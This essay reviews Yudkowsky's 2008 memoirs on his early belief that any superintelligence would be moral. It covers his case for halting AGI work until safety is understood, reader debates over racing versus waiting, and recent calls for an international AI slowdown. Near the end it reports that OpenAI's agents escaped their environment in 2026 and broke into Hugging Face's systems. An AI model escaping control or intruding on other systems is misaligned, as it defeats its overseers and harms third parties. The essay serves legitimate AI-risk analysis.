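Now *p* matters a great deal. If the gain and loss are equally large, *p* has to exceed one half. A defender of the argument could correctly say that if nothing is right, it isn't right to respect people's wishes either. But people who want to live don't need proof that anything is right before they try to stop someone from killing them.

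Step 3 is also flawed. Eliezer1997 assumed that if something is right, there is a reason for doing it that would persuade every possible mind. *That Tiny Note of Discord*, the memoir of 23 September, says the flaw was that he equated "right" with "universally compelling" without justifying it. A philosopher may believe in objective moral truths and still doubt that every mind that learned them would care. A paperclip maximizer could know all of ethics and use the knowledge only to predict what humans will do. A reader who had once held the same view added that somebody would have to tell the machine how to recognize the meaning of life when it found it. Writing that test would require choosing much of the answer in advance.

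The rush in step 4 also depends on step 3. If every superintelligence will find the right goals by itself, it doesn't matter which one we build. Until 2000 Yudkowsky was willing to try anything that might work, preferably all at once and on the scale of the Manhattan Project. But if only some designs would find the right goals, the choice of design matters more than speed.

In the 1998 post, he reasons much as he later remembered. He wrote that he was "still sure that the Powers will be ethical", using Vinge's word for superintelligences. His dedication to the Singularity, he wrote, was "fairly unaffected" as the probabilities of the various outcomes ranged from 0% to 90%, as we would expect of someone who thought that *p* cancels out.

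But the post does not fit everything in the memoirs. On 24 September 2008 Yudkowsky wrote that his early attitudes had assumed progress toward superintelligence to be good "without a hint of danger". Ten years earlier he had already considered that ethical Powers might take humans apart "for spare atoms", simply because it was efficient. He was prepared for everyone he loved to die, and asked whether it would be so horrible if humanity died giving birth to something greater. So he had seen that humans might be in danger, but he never doubted that the killing would serve some good purpose. In the same post he said that large parts of "Staring into the Singularity", published a few months after he read Vinge, were wrong. At the time, he had believed that ethical Powers would let him survive and become one of them.

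He seems to have taken his readiness to accept these deaths as a sign that he was thinking honestly. He wrote that a good philosophy contradicts you instead of conforming to your wishes. Checking whether a conclusion is unwelcome is a reasonable test for wishful thinking, but it could not help him here, because an unwelcome conclusion can still be wrong.

### Friendly AI as a fallback

By 2000 Yudkowsky believed he had proved that nobody had a legitimate reason to fight over the Singularity, since a superintelligence would do what was right for everyone. Then it occurred to him that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life was meaningless. At first he answered that their preferences wouldn't matter in that case. But these people would still have a motive to support a rival project that promised to respect their wishes, so he had not ruled out conflict after all.

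He also thought of Brian Atkins, who had put up the money to start the Singularity Institute. Atkins would presumably want to live whatever the meaning of life turned out to be, and Yudkowsky felt that someone who helps you out of altruism shouldn't end up regretting it. He wouldn't hide the problem from Atkins, because he tried to live as though anyone might read his thoughts. So he began his work on Friendly AI by asking how to give an AI a fallback morality in case it could not derive one from pure logic.

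It was a small repair to a theory that he still believed, but its effect was much larger, because he now had to work out how to write a morality into a machine instead of leaving the question to the machine. A reader of *That Tiny Note of Discord* noticed that Yudkowsky had also stopped asking what is right in the abstract and begun to ask what particular people want, which is the *L* missing from his earlier calculation.

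Yudkowsky concluded in 2008 that he had improved because he worked on the details, and that he would have improved just as much if he had started for some other reason. He added that hard work isn't always enough, because some people lack the ability. Three days later, in "The Level Above Mine", he considered whether he might lack it himself, and put the physicist E. T. Jaynes above his own level.

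Eliezer2001 did not admit that he had been wrong. Because he had a contingency plan, he could allow a 10% chance, then a 20% chance, that his old view was mistaken without changing most of his strategy. He gave up a 1999 idea for an open-source project to build a self-modifying AI, but he still wanted the Institute to start programming as soon as it had enough money, and he still thought scientists should share everything. Yudkowsky later wrote that he should have stopped and rethought every belief that depended on the one he had lost.

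One reader defended the younger Yudkowsky, arguing that most new facts do not require us to abandon our whole set of beliefs and that keeping a strategy often works. Changing a probability in small steps is also normal when the evidence comes in small pieces. His mistake was to keep the same plan as the probability changed. Even a 20% chance that a superintelligence will not become moral by itself is a very good reason not to build the first one that works.

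His main publication from this period, the long technical document "Creating Friendly AI" (2001), partly supports the memoirs. In it, Yudkowsky argued at length that people wrongly expect an AI to be selfish or to rebel as a human would, then discussed how to design Friendly goal systems. A later reader was surprised to find a whole chapter on why an AI would probably not learn to retaliate, as though this were one of the most likely ways for things to go wrong. That fits his recollection that he did not yet understand the danger from a machine that feels no hostility. But a book-length design is a lot of work for a contingency plan, so he may have taken the problem more seriously in 2001 than he acknowledged in 2008.

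### Evolution, human intelligence and a plot device

In 2002 Yudkowsky drafted "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence", a book chapter published in 2007. It contrasted human intelligence, which can look ahead, with natural selection, which has to try everything out in reality. A reader named Emil Gilliam pointed out that Yudkowsky's design for an AI looked much like his description of the human mind. Yudkowsky replied that a "Completely Alien Mind Design" would probably be too hard for human engineers to understand and build. By 2008 he thought this was an excuse. People suppose that a flying machine needs feathers until they understand flight, and then they can build many kinds of aircraft.

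Yudkowsky wrote in *My Naturalistic Awakening* that a science-fiction story he never finished changed his mind. Its plot involved a physical effect that forced a certain outcome, which meant that whatever led to the outcome had to happen too, and so on back into the past. The effect did not think and had not evolved, but it got results that would otherwise have been wildly improbable. He now had three examples instead of two, and he asked what they had in common. His answer was that each one "squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible."

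AI researchers already had a similar definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals. Yudkowsky thought the difference was important because the word "goal" makes us imagine someone who wants things. We then expect an AI to wonder whether its goals are wise, or to realize that its programmers meant something else, though we wouldn't expect this of a physical effect. He came to picture an AI as a machine with a model that predicts what each action would lead to and a utility function that ranks the results. A better model makes the AI better at getting what ranks highest but doesn't change the ranking, so programmers who want it to care about people have to build that into the utility function.

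He then reconsidered the AI he had wanted to build in 1997. To the extent that the design made sense, the AI would have turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stored energy with no use, presumably because it would have been preparing for a purpose it never discovered. He had been ready for humanity to die for something greater, but now saw that its death would have achieved nothing, and he asked how he had missed this "for six damned years".

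A reader, Roko, objected that not every mind maximizes a utility function. He imagined a world with two states, A and B, and a program that switches between them forever. No ranking of the two states can explain its behavior, because it leaves each one as soon as it gets there. Legg suggested a utility function that rewards switching. Roko answered that if a utility function can rank whole histories, every possible agent maximizes one, so calling an agent a maximizer is uninformative. Hanson had said something similar about preferences. Yudkowsky agreed that humans are not expected utility maximizers.

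He therefore could not conclude that every AI will behave like the machine he pictured, or that an AI with messier motives must be dangerous. But Eliezer1997 had claimed that every superintelligence would be moral, and one possible exception is enough to refute that. How likely the exception is depends on how people build AI, which we can't infer from the definition of optimization.

Yudkowsky warned that his dates were unreliable. He could hardly bear to read his old writing, people who had been there had corrected him once, and he was not sure in what order things had happened. One reader remembered most of it happening about a year earlier, and recalled feeling intense relief when "Creating Friendly AI" appeared in late 2000 or early 2001. That date fits the start of his work on Friendly AI better than it fits the idea of an optimization process, which he placed after the 2002 draft. In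 *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he dated his look back at the 1997 proposals to late 2002, when he also decided to stop. He had certainly changed his mind by December 2004, when he asked in a mailing-list post, *Re: Conservative Estimation of the Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, why he had been "so mistaken earlier in my life" in thinking that superintelligences would inevitably be benevolent.

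## The Magnitude of His Own Folly and the case for stopping

*The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, posted on 30 September, describes what Yudkowsky did once he no longer believed that every superintelligence would be good. He explains why, after seeing what his 1997 design would have done, he decided in late 2002 not to build any AI until he knew how to make it safe. He thought other researchers should do the same. Much of the argument in the comments was about whether stopping makes sense when other people keep going.

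### "I'm not ready"

Yudkowsky had persuaded an admirer of evolutionary algorithms that finding the right measure of fitness would not be enough to make an AI Friendly. The admirer was horrified at having "almost destroyed the world". Yudkowsky did not want to say this about himself, because it would have made him feel important just when he needed to feel foolish. He also rejected the excuse that he had never come close because he had no code to run. He had seriously proposed the equivalent of building a gun, loading it, putting it to his head and pulling the trigger. His plan was reckless whether or not he could have carried it out, and he had kept to it for six years.

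Someone who wants to build AGI can lose respect by saying "I'm not ready to write code." Yudkowsky thought the public and other AGI researchers respected people who had code, and gave some credit to people who promised to start as soon as they had funding. Anyone else looked no different to them from the six billion people who did not know how to build an AGI. He challenged readers to name one other person who intended to build an AGI, admitted to lacking some necessary knowledge, and was working to get it. Ben Goertzel, who had his own AGI project, replied that this was ordinary theoretical AI research and that plenty of academics did it. Yudkowsky answered that those academics no longer expected their research to end with them writing an AGI. A later reader pointed out that physicists and chemists seem to have no trouble saying they don't understand something yet.

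Yudkowsky thought he had taken so long less because of status than because he had not felt that failure could really happen, like a teenager who knows about car accidents but doesn't wear a seat belt. He always wore his own seat belt, but he had thought the future was indestructible, because he believed that if humanity survived long enough to build a superintelligence, the superintelligence would be too smart to go wrong. He summed up the lesson as "Nature was allowed to kill me", even if he followed the rules of science and was a nice person. He suspected that other researchers had the same blind spot, and could easily imagine a headline about a rival's success but not six billion deaths from their own mistake.

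His argument for stopping goes roughly like this:

1. The facts determine what it takes to build a safe AI. Even the best project in the world fails if it falls short of that, because nobody is grading it on a curve.
2. People who do not know the rules cannot work out what their ignorance will cost them.
3. So nobody should go ahead until they know that the ground is safe.

Being unable to estimate the cost of ignorance doesn't by itself justify stopping, because the cost might be low. People walk across unfamiliar fields every day, and refusing to move makes sense only if you have reason to expect landmines. Yudkowsky's reason came from his account of optimization, in which safe designs were a tiny target in a huge space, so someone who doesn't know where to aim will miss. When he explained this to researchers, they asked how he could be sure they wouldn't win the lottery. His own experience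 is limited evidence, because he had found a danger in only one design, and he doubted that the design had even been coherent.

The argument also assumes that the first serious mistake will be the last. A reader called homunq expected researchers to build machines with IQs of 10, 20 and 30 long before they built one with an IQ of 500. On the way they would make many smaller mistakes and learn how unstable machines tend to go wrong.

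### What would count as safe

Samantha Atkins asked whether any human could be 100% certain that a design would not destroy humanity. Yudkowsky said he was not asking for that. He wanted a precise statement of what Friendliness means, a mathematical proof that the AI has this property when it starts (assuming the computer chips work), and a formal theory of how the AI would decide whether to modify itself. He thought no lower standard would make people really think about the problem. This is a good reason to aim for a proof, but it does not show that an AI without one will fail.

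Yudkowsky did not have the precise statement yet. A reader called Caledonian wanted a formal definition of "Friendly" before taking him seriously, and Tim Tyler asked whom the AI was supposed to be friendly to. Yudkowsky referred them to Coherent Extrapolated Volition, his proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought about it better. Tyler objected that people want different futures. Another reader hoped that most of these differences come from upbringing, character flaws and lack of information, and would shrink if people knew more. Yudkowsky distrusted formal definitions that come too early, because people label things they don't understand and then write logic about the labels. That warning is fair, but without a definition there is nothing to prove, so researchers who followed his rule in 2008 would have had to stop without knowing exactly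 what would allow them to start again.

Phil Goetz thought the argument resembled Pascal's wager, in which the infinite reward of heaven makes it rational to be a Christian however unlikely Christianity is. In his reading, if destroying the world is bad enough, even a tiny risk of it outweighs everything else. Another reader added that the same reasoning could have delayed the water wheel. Nick Tarleton replied that Pascal gives no good reason to think Christianity more likely than a religion that saves only non-Christians, and that the case for Friendly AI doesn't have this flaw. The comparison also fails because Pascal's argument is supposed to work even at tiny probabilities. Yudkowsky's depends on his belief that an AI built without full understanding would almost certainly be fatal, so someone who puts the risk at one in a billion can't use it.

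### Safe but second

Shane Legg, who had also criticized Yudkowsky's measure of optimization, expected Friendliness to take longer to solve than AGI. He therefore thought that anyone who insisted on solving Friendliness before building anything would probably not build the first powerful AGI. He also thought that people who worked on safety without a concrete design would miss important things.

Yudkowsky replied that safety is part of designing the AI. "Do the right thing", he wrote, "is not a module, it is the AI." He described Friendly AI research as AGI research that rules out large classes of unstable designs, and said you can't see what the problem demands until you stop thinking about your rivals and the time left. This answers Legg's worry about working without a design, but not his worry about time. Legg said the reply did not change his point. He argued that one small group was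 attempting a harder problem with fewer methods, so one of its many competitors would probably build AGI first. He would rather have a machine that "will only probably kill us" than one that almost certainly would, so he wanted to make the first powerful AGI as safe as possible.

Vladimir Nesov, another reader, defended Yudkowsky so well that Yudkowsky wondered who was "channeling" him. Nesov did not demand certainty either. He wrote that if you know a plan has even a 1% chance of success, you already have a design for a Friendly AI, though maybe not a very good one, and you should use it if the alternative is almost certain doom. He objected to plans that people merely hope will work, and compared them to having 100 bits of a 150-bit key, where finding 10 more at the last minute is useless unless you also find the other 40. Those 10 bits make a single guess 1,024 times more likely to succeed,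 but its chance is still only about one in a trillion.

Legg asked for a concrete example of when you would not want to make the first powerful AGI safer. Nesov replied that nobody can make an AGI safer without fully solving the problem, and gave no example.

### Yvain's question

Yvain, the pen name of the blogger Scott Alexander, agreed that "I need to beat my competitors" could be a bad excuse for taking risks. But he thought Yudkowsky's AI would already be more likely to be Friendly than a careless rival's. If so, Yudkowsky should keep researching only as long as he was confident he could still finish first. Yvain asked when going ahead would have a better expected result than more research.

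Invented numbers make the question clearer. Let *f* be your chance of being first, *s* the chance that your AI is safe, and *r* the chance that a rival's is safe. If only the first AI matters, the chance of a good outcome is

*fs* + (1 − *f*)*r*.

Suppose *r* is 5%, your AI would have a 10% chance of being safe if you went ahead now, and more research would raise that chance to 50%.

| Choice | Chance of being first | Chance that your AI is safe | Chance of a good outcome |
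|---|---|---|---|
| Go now | 90% | 10% | 9.5% |
| Wait and stay in the race | 40% | 50% | 23% |
| Wait and fall far behind | 5% | 50% | 7.25% |

Waiting more than doubles the chance of a good outcome in the second row and lowers it in the third. With these numbers, waiting is better as long as you keep more than a 10% chance of being first.

Yudkowsky can't escape this trade-off just by saying that the facts set the standard, because you can still be unsure whether you will meet it. He needs the stronger premise that an AI built without full understanding has practically no chance of being safe, whoever builds it. If the 10% and the 5% are both zero, going now has no chance of success, while waiting gives a 2.5% chance even if you fall far behind. When Legg wrote that Yudkowsky's group was unlikely to be first, one reader answered, "then we're all doomed". A 2.5% chance is almost as bleak,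 but waiting is still the better choice.

Nesov's key illustrates this premise but does not prove it. Every bit of a key has to be right, and we don't know that the same is true of an AI's goals. Tyler expected a range of outcomes, some better for humans than others, instead of pass or fail. If he was right, partial safety work is worth something and Yvain's question needs an answer.

In his reply to Yvain, Yudkowsky discussed the chance of still being first after a delay. Generalizing, as he said, from one data point, he concluded that there is a limit to how intelligent someone can be and still rush ahead, and he took his own past selves as that limit. Eliezer2002 finished "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence" less than four months before he stopped. Yudkowsky thought that rivals who stayed reckless for years were less able than that, and that their careless methods would waste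 much of their time. A later reader, William Quixote, doubted this, arguing that oil executives are intelligent and effective but still seem willing to risk other people's lives. An institution can also push a careful person into acting on its values.

Another reader suggested that a group could finish second and still help by combining its work on Friendliness with the winner's AGI. In the last row of the table, if this raised the rival's chance of being safe from 5% to about 7.4%, waiting would be as good as going now. Legg wanted something close to this arrangement. Nesov accepted it only if the winner halted and let the safety researchers solve the whole problem.

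### Past mistakes and present confidence

A reader named Cormac asked how much Yudkowsky's past failures had affected his confidence in his current thinking. Yudkowsky replied that anyone can write in a confident or a doubtful style, and that readers should look at what he did. He now held ideas about AI to a much higher standard and had not yet written any code. He was also preparing for the possibility that someone else would have to take over his work. This is a reasonable answer about how carefully he would build an AI, but it is less helpful for judging how far to trust his predictions.

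Garfinkel (2022) took up that question in *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, after Yudkowsky began saying publicly that AI was almost certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel argued that people should give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of other smart people who have thought about the subject for a long time. Garfinkel's clearest examples are old. In 1999 Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would lead to human extinction by default. In 2001 he expected his small team to build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. In the 2008 debate with Hanson, he predicted that a few programmers with little computing power could suddenly transform the world, whereas AI progress since then has depended on enormous amounts of computing and data.

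Garfinkel also thought that Yudkowsky had overestimated the strength of several arguments for AI risk and had not shown publicly that he had learned from this record. The memoirs mattered little here because Yudkowsky explains in them why he took so long to worry about an AI's goals, which is a different mistake from predicting dramatic events too soon and too confidently.

Garfinkel acknowledged that he had picked unfavorable examples. Other readers objected that Yudkowsky was very young at the time of the oldest ones and had since disowned his early work, and that he had called the 2008 or 2010 date "only a guess". Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, argued that anyone who breaks new ground will have a mixed record, and that most people with a clean record have never made a big claim. He agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but thought people should still take the general direction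 of his views very seriously.

Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, replied that the exact probabilities can matter a lot. Preventing a pandemic that would kill everyone has long-term value only if AI doesn't kill everyone anyway. If AI has a 50% chance of doing so, the work loses half its value. If the chance is 99.99%, a figure Shah had heard secondhand as Yudkowsky's, the value falls by a factor of 10,000. Garfinkel later accepted that he should have either defended his conclusion about deference more fully or dropped it, but he still thought the record showed a bias toward dramatic predictions.

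The memoirs are good evidence that Yudkowsky can give up a belief he has built his life around, but weak evidence for the belief that replaced it, because he had also been very sure of the old one. His forecasting record matters more for the premise that partial safety is worth almost nothing, which is also a very confident prediction, than for the advice to stop, since people who predict badly have more reason to be careful.

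### From one project to a worldwide halt

When Google bought DeepMind, the company Legg had co-founded, a LessWrong user asked in *Google may be trying to take over the world* whether anyone had politely talked to Google about not accidentally killing all humans. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009) describes an earlier Halloween talk in which Legg predicted that by the early 2020s researchers would be running almost human-level AI on supercomputers, with no practical theory of Friendly AI. Yudkowsky's institute, now called MIRI, has also lost hope that the theory will be ready in time. MIRI (2024) judged an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless governments act together to suspend frontier AI research. In its January 2024 strategy update, MIRI called for an international halt until people understand the technology far better, and Yudkowsky and Nate Soares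 also argued for a halt in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A halt applies the 2008 rule to everybody and answers Legg's objection, because nobody falls behind if everyone stops, but it works only if governments can enforce it.

In July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow AI down, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. SmarterX lists Legg among the signers, along with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signers did not propose slowing down immediately. They asked for the means to do so, which the world lacks, according to the letter quoted by Fortune (2026). In August, OpenAI's agents escaped from their intended environment and broke into the systems of another AI company,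 Hugging Face. OpenAI paused parts of its work, the kind of lesson from a smaller mistake that homunq had expected. Pachocki then wrote that no lab had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

An earlier report, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), uses the game's name because any lab that slowed down alone would fall too far behind. The name fits only if each lab does better by going ahead, whatever the others do. A lab that expected its next AI to kill everyone would gain nothing by building it first. Labs that feel they have to race must think their own AI is safer than a rival's, as Yvain assumed, or that they can still profit from several more models before the danger becomes serious. Yudkowsky had hoped people able enough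 to build such machines would see the danger and stop. Many of them now see it but are waiting for a way to stop together.
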